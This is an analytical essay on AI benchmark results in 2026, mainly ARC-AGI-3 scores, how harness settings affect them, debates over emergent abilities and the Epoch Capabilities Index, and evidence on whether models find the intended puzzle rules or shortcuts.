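ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures of the two models. To find them, the staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and then checked the findings by hand.

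The most frequent failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had found that another applied paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the target, and it scored zero.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout. Tetris, Frogger and Pong come up in other replays. The model adopted a whole theory of the game because of a superficial resemblance, then wasted moves testing it.

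Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, and the model never recovered. As in the invented grid puzzle, a wrong rule happened to give the right answer, but here the next level exposed the mistake.

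Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept returning to other possibilities. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is a little weaker because the model did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate mode to get it to describe its thinking.

Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 1.5%. Before testing it, ARC Prize had rewritten the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization did not retest the six earlier models, because this would have cost about $40,000. Some of the small improvement may therefore be due to the prompt.

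GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, made the first substantial gain, scoring 7.8%. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post by the blogger Alberto, quotes ARC Prize's finding that Sol was the first verified frontier model to finish a game. Sol nearly always identified the main mechanics, and its failures came later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a longer plan, which is a different problem from the one Opus 4.7 had in cd82.

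About two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and finished five public games that no model had finished before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated the games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize had time to test it at only one reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

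### What the model could remember

OpenAI thought its model Sol had scored too low and looked for the reason. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders identify two features of the official harness that limited what Sol could remember.

First, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to work out much of the game again on every turn. Second, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

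Bigio and Sanders kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with *compaction*, summarising a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In one game where no frontier model had got beyond the first level on the official leaderboard, Sol now finished all six levels.

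This also affects how we should read the replays of earlier models. GPT-5.5's habit of reopening questions it had already answered could come from poor judgement or from losing its train of thought after every move, and we can't tell which from the replays.

François Chollet accepted much of the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that a harness built for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as testers reported settings and costs clearly.

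### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. With the *Standard harness*, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write down. With the *Provider Adapter harness*, the software also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction when the history gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games for each setting of reasoning effort:

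| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

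The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each column. Effort made little difference with the adapter, and the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% is too small to mean much. More effort usually helped a great deal with the Standard harness, although the model did worse at low effort than with none. The adapter runs cost less at every setting. On the games that Astra solved under both conditions, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

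The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the handling of the game's history may account for a large part of the gain there. This is only a guess, because the table doesn't test the two changes separately.

One argument for treating 62.7% as the fair figure is that it can be compared with other models' scores, because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts these two numbers in the same row of a table and explains the change of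 harness in a footnote. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still about eight times Sol's 7.8%.

The other argument is that a general intelligence should be able to win without help. The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to win and leaves the model to choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under those conditions.

Its earlier experiments show why it distrusts outside help. It hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another, bp35. The harness supplied a strategy that happened to suit some games, so a high score with such a harness partly measures its designers' work.

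That objection is weaker against the adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history gives it no information about the games. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, and any developer can turn them on. The comparison with people also supports using the adapter, because the participants in San Francisco remembered what they were thinking from one move to the next. A person who forgot everything except a few written notes after each keypress would probably need more moves too.

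The right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models is 62.7%, but 99.9% seems more relevant to whether a system that people can use today learns these games as efficiently as a person, provided that "system" includes the software that manages the model's memory. ARC Prize now reports both figures.

Comparing Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol directly with the adapter would require a score for Sol on the semi-private games with the same settings. The closest figure is OpenAI's own 38.3% on the easier public games. If the settings raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would reach about 22%. This rough extrapolation suggests that Astra improved greatly on Sol under either condition and that the harness alone can't explain the rise.

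Even the lower figure is high by human standards. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on harder games. The estimate favors OpenAI's own model, but it fits the finding that people finished fewer than half of their attempts.

### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person, and that action efficiency would continue to distinguish models from people. It now sees something closer to all or nothing, where a frontier model that has grasped the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

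This is good evidence against the idea that Astra wins by trying everything, since blind search uses many moves. It doesn't show that Astra learns more cheaply than people in every sense. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can consider a move for as long as it likes without losing points. The maximum-effort run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. People also earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they used, so they had little reason to be economical. (The models weren't told how ARC Prize would score them either.)

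Astra's notes give some idea of how it kept track of a game. In s5i5, the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, and Astra recorded one plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, so the plan was to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, retract the colour-10 one to length 2, then shorten the colour-8 one to length 1. Astra invented this notation itself, and made up similar shorthand for positions, controls and turn counts in other games.

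ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. Such notes are useful when a model can keep only what it writes down. Astra's notes show that it could state the relevant parts of a game in a form it could act on, though they don't fully record how it chose its moves.

In a separate test, ARC Prize ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, plus a fourth to check those predictions against what happened on the screen. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

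### After Astra

Other companies' models reached similar scores within about two months. The figures below come from the results that ARC Prize had listed by 20 November 2026, with each model's ARC-AGI-2 score for comparison:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
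| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Sol's score in the list comes from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter, so a difference between two rows may reflect the harness as well as the model.

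Even so, a high score on the grid puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but about 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. The puzzle scores don't capture whatever causes the larger gap, which could be memory, planning or training on similar games.

The results for Astra also cover only the semi-private games, which the designers say carry a small risk of leakage. By September, OpenAI's servers had already processed these games in tests of several earlier models.

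ARC Prize describes Astra's result as meaningful progress toward generalisation, though not as AGI. It also notes that even with perfect security, the games would still be limited by their narrow scope, fixed format, deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. Deterministic mechanics mean that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can rely on a rule once they have found it. Closed-ended goals mean that there is a definite point at which the player has won. Many real tasks are neither deterministic nor closed-ended, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where part of the work is deciding what would count as a good result.

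## When a rise in scores counts as a threshold

The argument from puzzle scores to AGI starts from the premise that the scores have crossed a threshold. They have certainly risen a long way, but people who call a result a breakthrough can mean three different things.

They may mean that a score passed a chosen line, such as the human average. A lot then depends on who chooses the line. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the average worker in the New York University study solved 77% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. The cheaper run of o3-preview, at 75.7%, fell just short of that average. The expensive run, at 87.5%, beat both the average and ARC Prize's 85% target, but not the two original testers. (Both runs used the semi-private tasks, so the comparison with 77% is rough.)

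They may instead mean a break in a trend, where scores jump or start to rise faster than before. Or they may mean a new kind of ability, where a system can do a task on which earlier systems did no better than chance.

A model can pass the human average, break sharply from earlier scores, or gain a new ability without doing the other two. A score that rises ten points every year will eventually pass the human average without any change in pace. Greenblatt's harness raised GPT-4o's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 5% to 43%, a sharp break from earlier scores, without changing the model. GPT-5.6 Sol became the first verified frontier model to finish an ARC-AGI-3 game, which looks like a new ability, but it scored only 7.8%.

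### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

The idea that new abilities arrive abruptly was popular well before the recent puzzle scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, but the version with 13 billion weights did far better. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the jump at 68 billion weights.

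Nobody could have predicted the jumps by extending the curve from the smaller models. On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause, but Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design.

The size at which a given ability appeared varied between models, however. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, were still close to guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

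### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of L parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the answer counts only when every part is right, then:

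accuracy ≈ p^L

The ARC-AGI grid puzzles use this kind of scoring, since one wrong cell makes an attempt fail. For a grid of 100 cells, the formula gives:

| Chance that each cell is right | Average number of wrong cells | Chance that the whole grid is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A model that moved steadily down this table would seem hopeless, then mediocre, then excellent, even though its number of wrong cells would fall throughout.

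Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right, more often than chance would allow. A short test can easily miss this, because a model that solves one puzzle in a thousand will usually score zero on a set of 100.

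They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also produced the effect on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

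This is a strong objection to inferring a new ability from a steep rise in scores. But I don't think the arithmetic applies well to grid puzzles, because errors on them are far from independent.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is false even for sums. In a grid puzzle, a solver can get every cell right if it has the right rule, but tends to get many wrong together if it doesn't. The formula better describes a solver that has found the rule and sometimes makes mistakes when writing out the answer.

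Exact scoring can make progress look too sudden, but giving credit for each correct cell can make a solver seem to be improving when it isn't. In the invented puzzle about the largest shape, the correct output is a 3-by-3 grid with five 7s in it. A solver that filled the whole grid with 7s would get five of the nine cells right without reproducing the shape.

### What the objection leaves standing

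Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. They noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and that models assigned steadily more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long string of correct parts.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

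Changing the measure does not remove every threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests models on two large sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and compares them by pre-training loss (how badly they predict text) instead of size. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, whether it was measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer.

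This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump, though it also changes what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the mirage argument is an argument against unpredictability. If an ability reliably appears at a known level of loss, developers could in principle predict it, so there would still be a threshold, but it would be less surprising.

More recent work has looked for abrupt changes inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection to all-or-nothing scores, uses continuous internal measures instead, and still finds discontinuities. Its models are small, so the result shows that such changes can happen, but not whether one explains the ARC-AGI scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

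*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly on one measure and gradually on another. A rise from 0.6% to 90% is a large practical change for someone who needs a completely correct answer, even if its cause was gradual, but the gradual measure is more useful for predicting how the next model will perform.

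### ARC-AGI-3 on another scale

Percentages can also mislead because they leave little room for movement near 0% and 100%. One alternative is the log-odds scale, which takes the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A score of 50% becomes 0, lower scores become negative, and equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. Here are four ARC-AGI-3 scores on both scales:

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
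|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | −5.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.4 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 22.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | 32.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Each gain is larger than the last in percentage points but smaller in log-odds. The odds rose about twentyfold, then fivefold, then fourfold. Progress could therefore seem to be speeding up or slowing down, depending on which scale is used.

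This is only an illustration. The models come from two developers, so the rows don't follow one system as it improves. ARC Prize also rewrote the prompt after testing GPT-5.5. An ARC-AGI-3 score gives more credit for using fewer moves, so a score of 30% doesn't mean a model succeeds 30% of the time. The odds calculated from it therefore have no literal meaning.

The log-odds scale also has distortions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, a difference of only a quarter of a percentage point, but that is 0.9 in log-odds, well over half the step from Opus 5 to Astra. Neither scale alone can show whether progress sped up.

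### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A break in the trend should be easier to recognise across many tests than on one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose. The index combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026.

Most models have taken only some of the tests, so the index has to compare them indirectly. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, then B's results connect A with C. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that does this for all the models at once:

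expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The log-odds of the expected score are α(C − D), so the index assumes that they rise linearly with capability. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

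Progress on a steep benchmark can look sudden even when the index rises at a constant rate. On the benchmark that Epoch AI lists as ARC-AGI, a model's score rises from 20% to 80% with a gain of about 13 index points. On WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, the same rise takes about 35 points. If the index rises 15 points a year, the first rise takes less than 11 months and the second takes more than two years.

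Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The method for detecting this apparent break in the trend is fairly rough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the approach behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested their detector on simulated data. It found an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. On the real data, they found progress had become 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their criterion.

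Other evidence makes the break more credible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight possible curves predict later results on four measures. Three measures showed an acceleration, which was best described by a separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The three that did are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where software can easily check answers during training. ARC-AGI puzzles and games are also easy to check automatically.

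The trend has no similar break at Astra. Epoch AI gave it 167 points in September 2026, 17 more than GPT-5 had received 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, compared with 14 or 15 in Epoch AI's estimates of the earlier trend. The difference is too small to mean much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an uncertainty range about seven points wide, or roughly half a year of progress.

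*General capability and capabilities generally* makes the more basic objection that the spacing between index values depends on the assumptions of the model used to calculate them, much as a 15-point difference in IQ need not represent the same difference in intelligence everywhere on the scale. If so, "16 points a year" is a useful summary of benchmark results but doesn't show that capability is growing at a steady rate.

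There may have been a break since then. Globaia reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models, so outsiders can't easily check it.

### Was Astra a step change?

ARC Prize described Astra as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". This is compatible with the steady Epoch index, because an average can hide a large change in one ability. In a simple average of 41 equally weighted tests, a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on one test would lift the average by only 1.3 points. The Epoch index isn't a simple average, but it also reduces each model to a single number.

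Ho and colleagues found that this number predicts most scores fairly well but doesn't capture some models' specialities. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that tests which are trivial for people and hard for models, as the ARC-AGI tests were designed to be, don't fit on a single scale of difficulty.

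According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness.

A rough calculation suggests that rise was unusually fast. Using the steepness Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, a gain of 15 index points a year would raise a model's log-odds by about 3.2 a year. From Sol to Astra, the log-odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 3.0 in eight weeks, about six times as fast.

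Some of this speed may come from the scoring. A player has to clear a game's levels in order, so small improvements on each level compound. A model with an independent 50% chance of clearing each level would finish a six-level game 1.6% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would finish it 53% of the time. The score also squares efficiency, so a model that halves its moves can quadruple its score on a level.

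There is fairly good evidence that scores on this test broke from the trend. Astra also crossed a clear threshold by beating the human baseline on nearly every level when it used the Provider Adapter. The evidence that Astra has a new kind of ability is weaker, because Sol and Opus 5 had already finished games and other models had kept similar notes.

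## Whether the model found the intended rule or a shortcut

In the invented puzzle about the largest shape, a solver is meant to count cells but could also draw the correct grid by comparing the boxes around the shapes. If models often succeed in that way, a high score is weaker evidence for the argument's second premise, that they can work out the rule a puzzle was about.

Psychologists distinguish performance from competence. *Performance* is what a subject does on a test, and *competence* is the underlying ability the testers want to measure. A student who has seen the exam in advance scores higher than their knowledge alone would allow, and one who has forgotten their glasses scores lower.

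Two things can raise a model's performance above its competence. One is a shortcut, an unintended rule that fits the examples, as in the RAVEN puzzles. The other is *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or close copies of them. A check for one problem may miss the other, because a model can take a shortcut on a puzzle it has never seen or recall the intended answer to one it has.

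Researchers have three main ways to check whether a model found the intended rule, and each can mislead. They can ask the model to state its rule, but it may not use the rule it states. They can change a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the symbols that stand for colours, and see whether the score falls, but a change that looks trivial may make a puzzle harder. Or they can write new puzzles, which can't have been in any model's training data, but these may be harder than the old ones.

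### Asking models for their rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used the first method on ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles. An earlier team that included Melanie Mitchell built the set around 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The puzzles have the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but are intentionally easier.

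The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with each grid written as rows of digits. Each model returned an output grid and a rule in plain English. For comparison, they used unpublished data from the earlier team, whose online participants had solved the same puzzles as coloured images and written down their rules. The researchers counted one attempt per puzzle for both models and people.

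Judged by grids alone, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles at medium reasoning effort and 75.6% when it could also run Python code, slightly more than the 73% that people solved.

The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle was built on. An unintended rule works on every demonstration but misses that idea. A wrong rule fails on at least one demonstration, though it can still give the right answer to the test input by luck. This sorting takes judgement, so four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules. Any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

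The table shows the results for puzzles with a correct output grid. The models worked from text at medium effort and could run Python.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
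| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. In the run without Python, which produced the headline score of 77.1%, o3's share was nearly 32%.

The human figure is less certain. Nearly a fifth of the rules behind people's correct answers were unclear or missing, and the earlier team collected no rules for wrong answers. If the unclear rules had the same mix as the clear ones, the human share would be about 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, but the data don't rule it out.

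We can also use the table to count only the puzzles where a solver gave both the right grid and the intended rule. By that count, o3 solved 55% and people solved between 54% and 68%. So o3's small lead over people shrinks to one point at most, and could become a deficit of up to 13 points.

All of this assumes that the model used the rule it stated. The researchers checked whether each rule matched the grid the model gave with it, and for o3 it did in 98% of cases. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the model reached its grids, although a model could in principle reach a grid some other way and then write a rule to match.

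### One unintended rule

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each input is a row of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour of the middle cell. A human participant stated almost exactly this rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that appear least often, sorting them in ascending order, and returning the second smallest, or the only value if there is just one. This rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the correct test answer.

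The following rows are invented, but they show how the two rules can agree for a while:

| Row | Middle cell | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 4 7 4 4 | 7 | 7 (the only value that appears once) |
| 2 5 8 | 5 | 5 (second smallest of 2, 5, 8) |
| 1 3 6 | 3 | 3 (second smallest of 1, 3, 6) |
| 8 2 5 | 2 | 5 (second smallest of 2, 5, 8) |

The rules give the same results on the first three rows but different results on the fourth. Claude's rule depends on the numerical order of the digits, which are only labels for colours. Red doesn't come before grey just because 2 stands for red and 5 for grey, and someone looking at the picture wouldn't think to sort them.

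Other unintended rules did not involve digits. In a puzzle about finding the bottom shape in an overlapping pile, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box. A shape partly hidden by others tends to have gaps, so this worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on the puzzle's other test inputs too. It would fail if the bottom shape were mostly visible. In another puzzle, only two outputs were plausible, and o3's rule did not identify what decides between them, so it would be right about half the time.

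The wording of the rules supports the same conclusion. Among correct answers, people's rules more often contained words for objects, such as "shape" or "square", and the models' rules more often contained words like "cell", "row" and "value". The researchers call this comparison preliminary because they chose the word lists themselves.

### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Beger and colleagues accept that a rule which fits every demonstration is a correct answer to the puzzle, and they describe unintended rules as a mismatch with human ideas rather than as errors. They also grant that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw rows of digits instead of pictures, which their study did not test. They object to inferring humanlike abstraction from high scores on the text version, and that inference fails whether or not people would use the same shortcuts.

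This seems right but incomplete, because the paper's figures suggest that unintended rules also lower the model's score. With Python available, o3 stated the intended rule on about 275 puzzles and drew the correct grid on 264 of them, or 96%. It stated an unintended rule on about 137 puzzles and drew the correct grid on only 76, or 55%. (These counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.) By definition, all 137 unintended rules worked on the demonstrations, but nearly half failed on the next grid.

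Some of the difference may arise because the puzzles on which o3 missed the intended idea were probably harder in other ways. But o3 nearly always drew the grid its stated rule called for, so drawing errors can't explain most of the failures. A rule that often fails on the next example from the same puzzle is a poor one to learn, whether or not it needs to match a human concept.

However, o3 could often find the intended rule. Across its four text runs, which used different settings, it stated that rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave o3 the same 48 test grids three times with identical settings, and its rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% of them. So a shortcut on a given puzzle doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because it may state the intended rule on another run.

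### When the score is too low

When the puzzles are shown as images instead of digits, accuracy understates how often the models find the intended rule. At medium effort without Python, o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles. With Python, which it used to run image-analysis software, it solved 29.2%. Yet it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and solved 5.8%, while Claude stated it for 14.4% and solved 6.9%.

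The models made visual errors, misjudging the size of a grid, putting objects slightly out of place or confusing colours. The researchers found such errors in about half of o3's answers. When the puzzles became pictures, o3's score fell by 46 points judged by its grids but by about 17 judged by whether it found the intended rules, so the grids alone would overstate its loss of reasoning ability.

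Producing the answer grid can be a separate difficulty from finding the rule, even when the puzzle is given as text. In puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture, the solver has to reproduce most of a large grid, and o3 scored 47% against 89% for people. In counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. A grid score therefore depends on reading the puzzle and writing out the answer as well as on finding the rule.

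### Replacing the digits

After seeing many rules that relied on the order of the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the ARC-AGI puzzles with a symbol and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. They ran GPT-5.2 at medium effort twice on each version of the public evaluation tasks.

| Test | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
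| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.2 scored about 14 points lower on ARC-AGI-1 when symbols replaced the digits. A solver that treated the digits as labels should score the same, since it could translate the symbols back into digits before starting. The researchers conclude that training on ARC tasks has fitted such models to the usual notation, so the standard score overstates how well they handle a new puzzle.

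The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they tried only one set of symbols on one model. Rows of punctuation marks may simply be harder for a language model to read, as missing spaces made text harder to read in the experiments of Mirchandani and colleagues. GPT-5.2 also kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, while the 2022 model text-davinci-003 kept only about half of its score when random words replaced the digits. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different puzzles and replacements, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 depends less on familiar symbols than the older model did.

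In arithmetic problems that replace digits with new symbols, the choice of symbols can matter more than the replacement itself. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave four models a key that assigned a new symbol to each digit, then asked for a simple sum in the new symbols. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, all four models got at least 94% right. In the hardest version, the symbols were words that spelled out a question, so that "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071. A solver that follows the key should do equally well in both versions. The reasoning model DeepSeek r1 fell from 96% to 40%, while OpenAI's o1 fell only from 100% to 94%.

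### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers had argued for years about how to interpret a fall like GPT-5.2's. The argument began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter-string puzzles based on changes like "abcd becomes abce". GPT-3 did better overall than the students. The psychologists took this and the results on three other kinds of analogy as evidence that the model had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

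Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string puzzles appear on many web pages, so GPT-3's training data might have included them. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt, and moved letters two places instead of one. In their alphabet, which begins x y l k w b, the string "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", because b comes two places after k.

GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the six puzzle types, while 121 students did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 could still remove a repeated letter and sort letters into order, neither of which requires supplying a letter that isn't already in the string. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3's earlier success had come from familiar material in its training data.

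Another difficulty is that Webb and his colleagues relied on their own intuitions to decide which answer was correct, as Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Lewis and Mitchell kept the same standard so that the results would be comparable.

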